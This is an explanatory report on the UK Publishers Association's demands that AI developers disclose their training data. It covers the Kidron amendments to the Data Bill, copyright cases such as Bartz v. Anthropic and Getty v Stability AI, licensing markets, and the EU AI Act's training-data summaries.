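# The UK Publishers Association's demands for AI training-data transparency

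## What the Publishers Association asks AI developers to disclose

The Publishers Association is the trade body for book, journal and educational publishers in the United Kingdom. It wants Parliament to make AI developers record the copyrighted works they use and disclose those records to the people and companies that own or control the copyright. The dispute is mostly about training data, the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need enormous amounts of text, and publishers say that developers have taken much of it from books and journals without asking or paying.

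The Association covers consumer books, education and academic journals, its chief executive, Dan Conway, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2022). Its members include the academic publisher Elsevier. Mandy Hill, the Association's president in March 2026, runs the academic side of Cambridge University Press & Assessment, and a Pearson executive has chaired the AI taskforce the Association set up for its members in 2023. In a February 2025 article, *Government consultation into AI and Copyright closes today*, Conway wrote that the industry was worth £11 billion to the UK economy, with 84,000 jobs and £4.4 billion in exports. Magazine and newspaper publishers have their own bodies, the Professional Publishers Association and the News Media Association, which also lobby on AI and copyright but do not speak for the Publishers Association.

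### What UK law already requires

Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce it and to communicate it to the public. Anyone else normally needs permission to copy it, usually through a licence. Conway argued in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), taken for an inquiry into large language models, that training involves these rights because developers must copy text to process it. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property lawyer at Brunel University London, agreed that training needs a licence, but acknowledged that some developers interpret the law differently. They might, for instance, rely on an exception for temporary copies. Conway replied that this exception does not fit works with economic value.

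A text and data mining exception lets people copy works for computer analysis without the rights holder's permission. The UK has had one since 2014, as Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex told the Communications and Digital Committee, but it covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial product cannot use it. In 2019 the European Union adopted an opt-out system, which also allows commercial mining unless the rights holder has reserved the right. The UK government proposed its own opt-out system in December 2024, and much of what the Association said in 2025 responded to that proposal.

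None of these rules obliges a developer to tell anyone what it copied. Publishers therefore ask for input transparency, which means disclosure of what material went into an AI system and how the developer obtained it. (Labelling the text or pictures that come out of the system is a separate matter, and the Association wants that too.)

Input transparency can be more or less detailed. A developer might name only the large datasets it used and the websites visited by its web crawler, a program that automatically goes through websites and copies their content. Work-level disclosure lets a rights holder tell whether a particular book, article or image was in the training data. The difference matters a good deal for books. Conway told the Lords in 2023 that models had ingested Books3, a database of 120,000 pirated titles. A novelist who learns that a developer used Books3 still has to find out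 which titles it contains, and a list of websites doesn't help a publisher that has never heard of the site the copy came from. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, to publish a summary of their training data, but that summary is far less detailed than a list of individual works.

### From a voluntary code to a legal duty

The Publishers Association made an early version of the demand in its *White paper on AI regulation PA consultation response* (2023), sent to the government that June. It asked for "full transparency of input sources and machine-readable metadata". Machine-readable metadata is descriptive information that software can search, such as a title or an author's name. The Association also wanted developers to acknowledge their sources and license any copyrighted data.

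Conway gave the Communications and Digital Committee a fuller account on 7 November 2023. He said developers should ask permission before ingesting a work, and then disclose what they have ingested, including material already in their models. They should also pay the rights holder and credit the source in what the system produces. He suggested that owners of large or valuable catalogues would strike direct deals for payment, while smaller publishers and smaller AI firms would use a voluntary collective licence, under which one body licenses many owners' works together.

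Lord Hall, a member of the committee, asked what transparency would look like for an individual copyright owner and whether such a person could cope with it. Conway said an author should at least be able to ask a developer whether it had trained on their books, and get an answer. He recognised that this leaves the work to the author and does not scale to millions of titles and many developers. So he also suggested a central, searchable repository of citations and metadata, where rights holders could look for works without sending a request about each one. To support this, developers would need to match the files they hold to identifiable works. Richard Mollet of RELX, Elsevier's parent company, expected developers to call this too difficult, but said that a developer that does not know what is in its system is hardly a responsible one.

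At that stage, Conway supported the round tables that the Intellectual Property Office, the government body responsible for copyright policy, was holding on a voluntary code of conduct. He thought they would "run aground" unless technology companies accepted that copyright applied to training, and he wanted legislation in reserve as a "handbrake" in case the talks failed. He said government principles could follow either "the EU version of transparency or the White House version". He did not want to leave the matter to the courts because he feared a decade of litigation between individual rights holders and developers.

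By February 2025 transparency had become the Association's first request. In his article that month, Conway asked for legislation requiring developers to record what they use and show those records to rights holders, which he described as the basis of a fair commercial marketplace. On the same day the Association called for "transparency regulations to lift the lid on AI usage", according to InPublishing's *Publishers Association releases statement*. The demand for record-keeping adds to the 2023 proposals, and it matters because a duty to answer questions is worth little if a developer can truthfully reply that it kept no list.

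Both statements were prompted by the close of the government's consultation. The Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* had asked how granular disclosure should be, what developers should reveal about their crawlers, what transparency would cost, and how to encourage compliance. Penguin's *Response to consultation copyright and AI* endorsed the Association's detailed submission, to which Penguin had contributed, and set out the core principles. On transparency, the principle was that "clear and effective" measures would unlock more licensing deals and needed "genuine enforceability". This shows that the Association wanted an enforceable duty, but not who would enforce it. Conway's article did not name a regulator, a penalty or the stages of a model's development that the records should cover.

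### The Kidron amendments

Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer (a member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party), proposed legal answers to those questions in amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government measure going through Parliament in 2025. The Lords first voted for her amendments on 28 January, as Press Gazette's *Lords amendments offer AI copyright protection for publishers* (2025) reported. Kidron's *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill* explained that crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK would have to comply with UK copyright law, wherever the training took place. Developers would have to identify their crawlers and give creators enough detail to recognise individual works. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, could fine firms that broke the rules, and copyright owners could also sue.

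The government removed the package in the House of Commons. On 7 May MPs voted down an attempt to restore it, as The Bookseller's *Data Bill's AI amendment to enforce copyright law on tech companies defeated* reported. Chris Bryant, the minister, argued for legislating on the subject "in the round rather than piecemeal".

Kidron returned on 12 May with a new clause, 49B, and its text in the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) is the best illustration of what work-level disclosure might mean as law. It did not impose the duty directly. Ministers would have had to write regulations, and lay a draft before Parliament within 12 months, on these lines:

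- **Who:** any business that makes an AI model available and either has a significant number of UK users or treats them as a target market. An American developer that trained its model in America would be caught. The regulations could go easier on small companies.
- **Which uses:** pre-training (the long first pass through a vast body of text), training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of material to adapt the model), and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents when a user asks a question and draws on them in its answer. "Any other data input" was in there as well.
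- **What a rights holder gets:** an "effective mechanism" to identify "all individual works that they own" among the material used.
- **Crawlers:** the name of each one, the legal entity responsible for it and the purposes it serves.
- **Enforcement:** provision for it was compulsory, under parts of the Bill that dealt with investigations and financial penalties.

The Publishers Association's request includes retrieval as well as training. A disclosure duty limited to training would not cover a system that was never trained on a journal article but fetches it whenever someone asks about it.

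The Commons rejected 49B on 14 May by invoking financial privilege, its right to overrule Lords proposals that have cost implications, according to The Bookseller's *Government's rejection of AI bill amendment unjust, says Society of Authors CEO*. Kidron responded with a less expensive version, 49D, which kept the duty to tell owners which of their works a developer had used and how it had obtained them, but said regulations "may" rather than "must" provide for enforcement. It also dropped the separate list of crawlers. MPs rejected 49D on 22 May, again on the ground of public spending, according to the magazine publishers' body PPA (2025). By 2 June the only remaining demand was that ministers make a statement on copyright infringement and bring forward a draft Bill.

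| Vote in the Lords | Disclosure to rights holders | Enforcement | Response of the Commons | Source for the Lords vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2025: 145 to 126 | Individual works, plus crawlers | Information Commissioner and private claims | Removed it in committee; voted 287 to 88 against restoring it | Press Gazette |
| 12 May: 272 to 125 | All individual works at every stage, plus crawlers | Compulsory | Rejected it on cost | UK Parliament |
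| 19 May: 289 to 118 | Works used and means of access | Optional | Rejected it on cost | UK Parliament |
| 2 June: 242 to 116 | None yet; a ministerial statement and a draft Bill | None | Rejected the statement as unnecessary | UK Parliament |

After the Lords defeated the government a fifth time, ministers put back their own amendments without any transparency duty, as InPublishing's *Government re-tables Data Bill amendments* reported. The two Houses agreed on the Bill on 11 June. Instead of Kidron's clause, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains two duties on the government, neither of which requires developers to disclose anything. Section 135 required an economic impact assessment of the policy options, and section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) gives the deadline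 for both as nine months. The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026.

### How far the Association stood behind them

The Association wanted a law of this general kind while the Bill was in Parliament, but it is harder to establish whether it wanted every clause of this one. It belongs to the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of creative-industry bodies and companies. The day before the first Lords vote, the coalition welcomed Baroness Kidron's focus on transparency in *Baroness Kidron's copyright and AI amendments* (2025). In May it urged the government to "adopt these modest amendments", InPublishing reported. The Association's members also protested outside Parliament, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms inch closer but Govt fails to defuse AI row*.

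Conway was less specific. After the Commons vote of 7 May, he told The Bookseller that ministers should "legislate for transparency requirements now", consult on licensing and drop the idea of copyright reform. He did not mention Kidron's amendment, although the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society named it in the same article and regretted its defeat. It is safest to conclude that the Association supported the amendment's aim and belonged to an alliance that supported its text, and to attribute details such as the Information Commissioner's role to Kidron.

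Allied bodies have also published longer lists of requirements than Conway has in his public statements, and these are easily credited to the wrong organisation. In *Written evidence (AIC0001)*, from December 2025, the Creative Rights in AI Coalition asked for disclosure of scraping methods and of the specific works used, including in fine-tuning and retrieval. The coalition wanted primary legislation because AI firms have strong incentives to stay out of a voluntary scheme. It also told the Lords not to copy the EU's approach, which it considered not detailed enough to be useful, whereas Conway had been willing to accept the EU version in 2023.

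The British Copyright Council (2024), a separate umbrella body, asked ministers for "technically detailed records" of works scraped and used, with metadata on their sources, how and when developers accessed them, and the legal basis for doing so. It had no settled view on who the regulator should be, but its options were the Intellectual Property Office, the Information Commissioner or a new body.

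### The poll of MPs

The Association tried to show that Parliament was on its side. Savanta (2025), a polling company, surveyed 107 MPs for it between 7 February and 13 March 2025 and weighted the answers by party, region, length of service and marginality. Knowledgespeak's *MPs call for AI transparency and fair compensation for copyright content* (2025) reported that 92% said developers should disclose their training materials to authors and publishers, and 86% supported fair compensation. Support for disclosure was higher among Labour MPs (95%) than Conservatives (82%). Compensation for past infringement had 79% support.

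Even if the 107 respondents, out of 650 MPs, behaved like a random sample, the headline figure would have a sampling error of about five points either way. That is too small to put broad sympathy for disclosure in doubt. The party figures are less reliable. Conservatives held fewer than a fifth of the seats, which suggests that their 82% rests on roughly 20 people. The client also had an obvious interest in the result, and MPs who agree that developers should disclose their materials have not agreed to any particular level of detail or cost. They were divided on cost. Of those polled, 26% thought transparency requirements could hinder innovation, 47% disagreed, and 45% thought compulsory compensation might raise development costs and slow progress. Two months later the Commons voted by more than three to one against restoring Kidron's clauses. MPs can support transparency without being willing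 to defeat a government Bill over it, and the poll did not measure that willingness.

### The demand in 2026

In March 2026 the Association published a report on the market for AI licences and restated its position. Conway asked ministers to pass a transparency law for AI developers and to rule out "any form of copyright exception", in remarks that the International Publishers Association (2026) reproduced. He meant all new exceptions, including any for science and research. He thought a research exception could do more damage than the opt-out the government had first proposed. It would directly affect academic publishers, who make up a large part of the Association's membership.

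The two parts depend on each other. Disclosure helps a rights holder make a claim only where copying without permission is unlawful. Under a broad exception, a publisher could have a complete record of what a developer had copied and no right to object. Under an opt-out, the record would mainly help publishers check whether developers had respected reservations of rights. Kidron had made a similar complaint about the consultation a year earlier, accusing the government of trading away copyright protection for "a vague promise of transparency".

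The Association got some of what it asked for that month. The government dropped its preference for an opt-out without choosing a replacement, and named creator control and transparency as one of four areas for further work. Conway welcomed both moves and said the Association would keep pressing for "legislative action" on transparency.

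## Why publishers say enforcement and licensing depend on disclosure

The Association's case for a disclosure law starts from the fact that copyright owners have to enforce their own rights. A publisher can't sue a developer for copying its book if it doesn't know the copying happened. The Association argues that if publishers could find out, developers would expect lawsuits and would have a reason to buy licences. Disclosure would also help after a licence is sold, because whoever divides the fee among authors and publishers needs to know whose work the developer used.

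Bosher told the Communications and Digital Committee in 2023 that people want to know whether a developer ingested their work so that they can enforce their rights, not "for the fun of it". The UK government has come to accept much of this argument and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), regards transparency about training inputs as necessary for both enforcement and a working licensing market.

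Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reported that 77% of the 13,574 authors surveyed by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society did not know whether AI developers had used their work. Publishers are not much better informed. Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026) described letters of claim that almost 40 members of the Independent Publishers Guild's group sent to several leading developers in February 2026, alleging that the developers "may" have trained on their books and journals without permission. The letters show that a publisher can threaten to sue without a disclosure law but can allege little when it does.

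Some evidence also suggests that lawsuits lead to licences. GEMA, the German music collecting society, brought a case over song lyrics partly to get licensing negotiations started, according to Lewis Silkin. Tom West is chief executive of Publishers' Licensing Services, a non-profit that manages collective licensing for publishers. He told Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, that the growing number of copyright cases was persuading AI companies that it was easier to buy a licence. But his first reason for expecting them to buy was that publishers are blocking crawlers and good material is getting harder to obtain without a deal.

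### What disclosure would add to a claim over one book

Suppose a small British press publishes a history of the herring trade, and somebody uploads the e-book to a pirate website. An American company trains a model on the site's files and offers a chatbot to users in Britain. The press writes to ask whether the company used the book, and gets no answer.

In a UK court, the press could argue primary infringement, meaning that the company copied the book in the UK. It would not have to prove that the company knew it was infringing. The press could also argue secondary infringement, which covers importing, possessing or dealing with an "infringing copy" and does depend on the defendant's knowledge. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* identifies the relevant provisions as sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988.

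| What the press must prove | Would work-level disclosure supply it? |
|---|---|
| It owns the copyright | No. The press has its own contract with the author |
| The company copied all or a substantial part of the book without permission | Yes, if the record identifies the book and the file; the press already knows whether it gave permission |
| For primary infringement: the copying happened in the UK | Only if the record says where the company did it |
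| For secondary infringement: the company imported or dealt in an "infringing copy" | Mostly no. A record of what went in does not settle whether the finished model counts as a copy |
| For secondary infringement: the company knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy | In part. It would help to show that the file came from a known pirate site |

Disclosure fully supplies only one item, but the press can't begin without it. English courts can order a defendant to hand over documents during a case, and sometimes before one, though a claimant needs more than a suspicion to get that far. (The press might also persuade the chatbot to reproduce passages from the book. That would be useful evidence, but a model can learn from a text without repeating it.)

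The cost of a lawsuit is a separate problem, which disclosure alone does not solve. English courts normally base damages on what the owner lost, which for the herring book might be the price of a modest licence. Suing an American technology company costs far more. Even with a perfect record of the copying, the press would pose little threat without the support of other publishers, a collecting society or a regulator. The fines in Kidron's first package would have dealt with this problem.

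### Books3

The publishers' best-known evidence of copying came from disclosure. The pirated Books3 collection circulated openly among AI researchers from 2020, and Meta named it among the training data of its first LLaMA model in early 2023. Conway relied on Books3 in his evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee later that year. He also argued that the models' output showed that developers must have trained them on published books.

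Conway's figure of 120,000 titles looks too low, and he did not explain his count to the committee. Alex Reisner, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, counted more than 191,000 books in 2023 and found author details for about 183,000 of them. In June 2025, the American federal judge William Alsup put the number at 196,640. The higher counts strengthen Conway's point about scale. Reisner had the whole collection and still couldn't say who wrote thousands of the books, so a disclosure law would have to require more than a list of file names, which would leave publishers with the same work to do.

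### Bartz v. Anthropic

Alsup's count comes from a lawsuit that three American authors brought in 2024 against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their case began with Books3, but the litigation revealed that Anthropic had also downloaded books from two much larger pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, an American defence that permits some copying without a licence. He refused to extend that protection to the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a central library, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

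The parties needed a list of books to divide the settlement money. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) defines the class as the owners of books in the downloaded versions of LibGen and PiLiMi "as contained on the Works List". The settlement comes to about $3,100 for each of the 482,460 works on the list before legal fees and expenses, close to the $3,000 estimate in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

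Owners claimed for 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. Writer Beware noted that, by some estimates, fewer than 10% of eligible people usually take part in an American class action. The high claim rate is the best available answer to Lord Hall's question in 2023 about whether a copyright owner could cope with transparency, because it shows that owners checked a list of titles when they had a reason to. But they had an unusually strong incentive of thousands of dollars per book, which a disclosure law would not provide.

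The court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Pawlak (2026) reported in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* that it overruled 53 objections and that owners of 1,802 works had opted out. The authors' lawyers did not expect payments to start before the end of the year, and warned that an appeal could delay them further. According to Pawlak, about 70% of the money would come in a first stage and the rest later, because Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027.

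*Bartz* supports the publishers' reasoning at nearly every step. Partial knowledge of the training data made a lawsuit possible, the lawsuit produced a list of works, and the list determined who would get paid. The case also shows that a court can obtain such a list without a transparency law, although the authors had to sue first, and they started from public knowledge that Books3 had been used.

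A British publisher may not get the same result at home. The pirate collections held around seven million works, and the settlement list covers about 7% of that number. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to the exclusion of foreign works and works without a US copyright registration. The herring book would probably not be on the list. American law also lets courts award fixed sums for each registered work without proof of loss, up to $150,000 where the infringement was wilful, and it lets a few authors sue on behalf of hundreds of thousands. UK copyright law offers neither. The American rules made Anthropic's potential liability enormous, which a complete list of titles alone would not have done. The settlement also did not establish that developers must pay for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that had bought every book could have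 trained on them without a licence.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Stability AI, a London company, developed the image generator Stable Diffusion using a public index of pictures on the web, and it accepted that these included at least some pictures from the photograph agency Getty Images. Getty therefore had the information about training data that book publishers say they lack, but it still lost most of its copyright case against Stability AI in the High Court.

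By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence that Stability had trained or developed the model in the UK, and it abandoned its claim for primary infringement in training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It also dropped a claim about the images that users could generate, because Stability had blocked the relevant prompts. Dropping these two claims also ended its claim based on database right, which protects investment in a collection of data. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later added wording to the court's order to make clear that she had not ruled on the abandoned copyright claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. It therefore remains undecided whether training a model in the UK without a licence infringes copyright.

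Getty still had its argument about imports. Stability had made the model available in the UK, and Getty said that producing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it there. Getty relied on this hypothetical to treat the weights as an infringing copy (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On 4 November 2025 the judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that a model which does not store or reproduce the works is not one.

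Disclosure could prove that the American company had used the herring book. If the same record showed that the training took place in Oregon, it would also confirm that the press had no UK claim for copying in training. Bosher told peers in 2023 that an owner can generally "sue where the harm occurs", but *Getty* shows how hard that can be when the harm is in Britain and the copying happened elsewhere.

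The Association takes a different view. Conway told the Communications and Digital Committee that developers infringe copyright when they collect, store and handle material. The High Court did not rule on that argument because Getty had withdrawn the claim that would have tested it. But the argument concerns what developers do with copies and doesn't resolve the problem of training abroad. Kidron's original package tried to resolve it by applying UK copyright law to that training. Without such a rule, a disclosure duty would give publishers less to enforce.

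Courts elsewhere have been more willing to rule on copying done abroad. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported that a Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose system generates music. GEMA won using the same kind of knowledge that did little for Getty. The court decided that German law on collecting societies gave it jurisdiction, applied American fair-use tests to the copying in the United States, and found infringement. It also held that the model itself contained copies of the songs, because users could extract them.

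In December 2025, the judge in Getty's case gave it permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy. It was due to put this to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a record of training data becomes much more useful to British publishers, since a model trained abroad could then infringe when it is brought into the UK. The appeal will not settle whether training in the UK is lawful.

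### A licensing market without a disclosure law

In March 2026 the Association published *Content Superpower*, its report on how book and journal publishers sell licences for AI. Publishers had licensed material for text and data mining for about a decade, and were selling licences for AI training by 2023. Licences for retrieval-augmented generation had become a significant part of the market. The number of publishers taking part was expected to almost double during 2026, according to *Content Superpower* (2026), a summary by UKSG, an association of librarians and publishers. Research Information's *Publishers call for AI transparency and copyright protection* reports that all major UK academic publishers were expected to take part by the end of the year. Lewis Silkin adds that some deals were worth millions of pounds, that most buyers were American technology firms, and that the Association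 put the market's true value at "many multiples of public estimates".

These figures are hard to weigh because none of the three accounts gives the number of publishers behind them, how the Association chose its sample, or the market's total value in pounds. "Almost double" could mean from ten publishers to nearly twenty or from a hundred to nearly two hundred. The UK has only a few major academic publishers, so 100% of them may be a handful of companies. Both growth figures were also forecasts. The Association had an interest in the result, because a thriving market is its main evidence that developers don't need a copyright exception. Still, the basic finding is credible, since academic publishers have sold mining licences for years and Mollet told the Lords in 2023 that the same licences could serve as the basis for developing AI models.

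This weakens the claim that fair licensing depends on disclosure. Conway called transparency the basis of a fair marketplace in February 2025, but a year later his organisation described an established market that had developed without it. Research Information says the organisation's report emphasised a different obstacle, blaming uncertainty over the government's consultation for holding the market back. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026), a House of Lords committee reached a similar conclusion that month, although the committee also wanted more detailed disclosure than the EU requires.

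Buyers are paying for continuing access, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A large journal publisher has millions of articles in clean files, many behind a paywall, and adds new ones every day. A developer that wants them for retrieval needs the new articles as they are published, and an old pirate archive doesn't have those. The publisher can refuse to supply them, so it has bargaining power whether or not it knows what the developer's earlier models were trained on.

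The publisher of a ten-year-old novel is in a weaker position. If the developer already has the text, the publisher can sell only permission, which is worth little to a company that expects nobody to find out it used the book. The case for disclosure is much stronger here. *Content Superpower* shows that some publishers can sell to developers without a transparency law, but not that the rest can do without one, or that those who sell get a fair price when only the buyer knows what it has already taken.

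### Smaller publishers and the collective licence

Those left out of the market are mostly small. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), a collective licensing body, said in evidence published by UK Parliament that direct deals tended to be between the larger developers and the larger publishers. In April 2025 the CLA and the bodies representing publishers and authors agreed to develop a collective generative AI licence for rights holders who cannot negotiate on their own, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). The licence covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and the CLA planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025.

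Publishers could not start opting in until March 2026. They choose which works to include, and the CLA puts those works in an online store that AI companies can use for a fee. Publishers' Licensing Services, which the Association part-owns, leads the project. When opt-ins began, the CLA had begun only "early discussions" with AI companies, Tobitt reported. Holloway reported in *BISG Launches 2026 AI Survey* that around 250 publishers later signed up. Neither Tobitt nor Holloway names a developer that had bought the licence.

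The scheme can do some of its accounting without a new law. If developers take books from the CLA's store, the CLA can record what it supplied and divide the fees accordingly, so a publisher would not need to ask the developer anything. But the CLA cannot use these records to detect a company that never comes to the store. A developer that already has a book from a pirate site does not need the CLA's copy, though a disclosure duty might give it a reason to pay. Whether that reason would be strong enough depends on the legal questions *Getty* left open and on the penalty for keeping false records.

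A transparency law like the one the Association wants would also leave licence prices secret, since Conway's demand does not cover what developers have agreed to pay the Association's larger members. West told Tobitt that many deals were happening under non-disclosure agreements. *AI licensing strategy for UK publishers* (Woods, 2026), a study for the magazine publishers' body, could draw on 73 publicly known agreements. A small press can learn from these that other publishers are selling licences, but they give it much less help in deciding what to charge.

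## What the EU's training-data summary reveals and what it leaves out

British publishers can already read the training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires, because providers publish them on the open web. If Parliament copied the EU rule word for word, as some technology firms would like, publishers would mostly get documents they can already download.

### Who must publish a summary, and why it lists no works

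Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This applies to open-source developers and to developers outside Europe. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Because the duty depends on where a company releases its model, not where it did the copying, it avoids the difficulty that defeated Getty's main claim in London.

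Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the summary's purpose as helping people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to "exercise and enforce their rights". It also limits the duty, since the summary should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed", and should take account of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) concludes from this that the law does not require a list of individual works, because such a list would be more than a summary.

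The summary does not fully serve its purpose, because it is not designed to show that a developer copied a particular book. The Commission points rights holders to other remedies, including an EU directive under which courts can order a party to hand over information. But seeking such an order means starting a legal case, often with little evidence.

### The template, field by field

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025. It covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. Providers do not have to disclose data used for retrieval-augmented generation unless the model is trained on it, although the Commission acknowledges in a footnote that retrieved material may matter to rights holders.

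| Field | What the provider must state | How much detail |
|---|---|---|
| Type and size of data | Whether it used text, images, audio or video, and what sort of content | One of three size bands for each type |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset, with a link | "Large" means over 3% of all the public data of that type; a general description covers the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has commercial licences from rights holders | Yes or no, and the types of data |
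| Other private datasets | Whether it obtained any from third parties | Names only if already publicly known |
| Crawled and scraped data | Its crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the main domains | See the domain rule below |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services | A general description of the services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated material for training | Names of models on the market; a description of others |
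| Other sources | Anything else, such as print that the provider scanned itself | A narrative description |
| Opt-outs | How it respected reservations of rights | A description of the measures |
| Illegal content | How it avoided or removed such content, which can include pirated works | A general description |

The summary's most specific requirement is that a provider list the top 10% of all the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large developer that scraped five million domains would have to name 500,000 of them, and a small firm that did the same would have to name 1,000. Both would give only each site's name ("example.com"), not the pages they copied.

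The rule applies only to scraping by the provider or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so a provider can name it without listing any of the sites in it. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the rule's scope soon after the template appeared.

For sites outside the top 10%, the Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer questions from rights holders. The recommendation covers only works that rights holders have themselves made available on a particular domain, so it does little to help a novelist whose book someone else uploaded to a pirate site.

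The level of detail required in the summary varies widely between data sources, to protect trade secrets. The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders who licensed it already know about the deal. Other publishers don't, so a small press trying to find out whether a developer pays for books will learn only that the developer has a licence with an unnamed rights holder. Providers can also keep the proportions of their data mix private.

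The size bands are so broad that they reveal very little about how much data a developer used. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Maynard compared 11 summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found six in the top band, including those for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a small open model. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own design for the template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced exact figures with these ranges.

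### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and does not mention books or journals. OpenAI describes the text as general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code "and other text". The Commission's examples for that part of the form include fiction, non-fiction and scientific text, so OpenAI could have given a more informative answer.

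OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and gives no link or dates for it. The template's licensing question allows for yes or no, but OpenAI added a third box marked "Other" and wrote that its partnerships "may include" access to archives and metadata. It also obtained private datasets from third parties and says they cover "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

OpenAI identifies the main domains it scraped only by type of site, including academic and research repositories and "document-hosting and sharing services". A journal publisher might suspect that its articles came from the repositories, and a book publisher might worry about the sharing services, but neither can check. The crawling period begins in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, and the company does not explain why.

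The summary is more useful on crawlers and piracy. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and says it obeys robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a website crawlers may visit. It also says it filtered out domains known for persistent infringement, using the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal". This gives some reassurance about pirate websites, but OpenAI doesn't say which ones it excluded, and filtering by domain would miss a pirated book on an ordinary file-sharing site.

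### How well other developers have complied

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them took effect. They developed 242 measures to grade the summaries. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers reported that four of the five passed and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The researchers pointed out that if small open-source teams could complete the form, well-funded companies could too.

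Many more summaries have appeared since. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by these researchers' colleagues and collaborators at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, had listed 80 summaries and graded 64 by early December 2026. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the lab could find none, though the lab calls this count preliminary. All the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The top grade, A+, went to summaries from smaller or publicly minded developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI.

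These grades mix matters that publishers care about with others that they don't, such as date formats, so the detailed scores are more informative. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gave OpenAI's summary for that model 48% for usefulness overall, but only 24% on scraped data and 8% on public datasets. The lab noted that OpenAI had not properly provided the list of domains. Good grades also don't prove that a summary is true because, as Maynard notes, nobody has audited the figures.

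The better summaries come from developers with simpler sources. According to Maynard, the Swiss model Apertus used only public datasets, and Bria trained its image model entirely on commercially licensed pictures. If a developer names a public dataset and links to it, a rights holder can download it and search for a title, even though the EU summary itself doesn't list individual works. Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using all six source types that Maynard compared, and rights holders cannot search their private collections.

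### Enforcement in December 2026

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. For models released before the duty began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish. They may leave gaps, as long as they explain them, where they cannot find the information or finding it would take disproportionate effort. Allowing these gaps matters to book publishers because the best-documented use of Books3 was in models from 2023 and earlier. It also shows why the Publishers Association wants a duty to keep records as well as disclose them.

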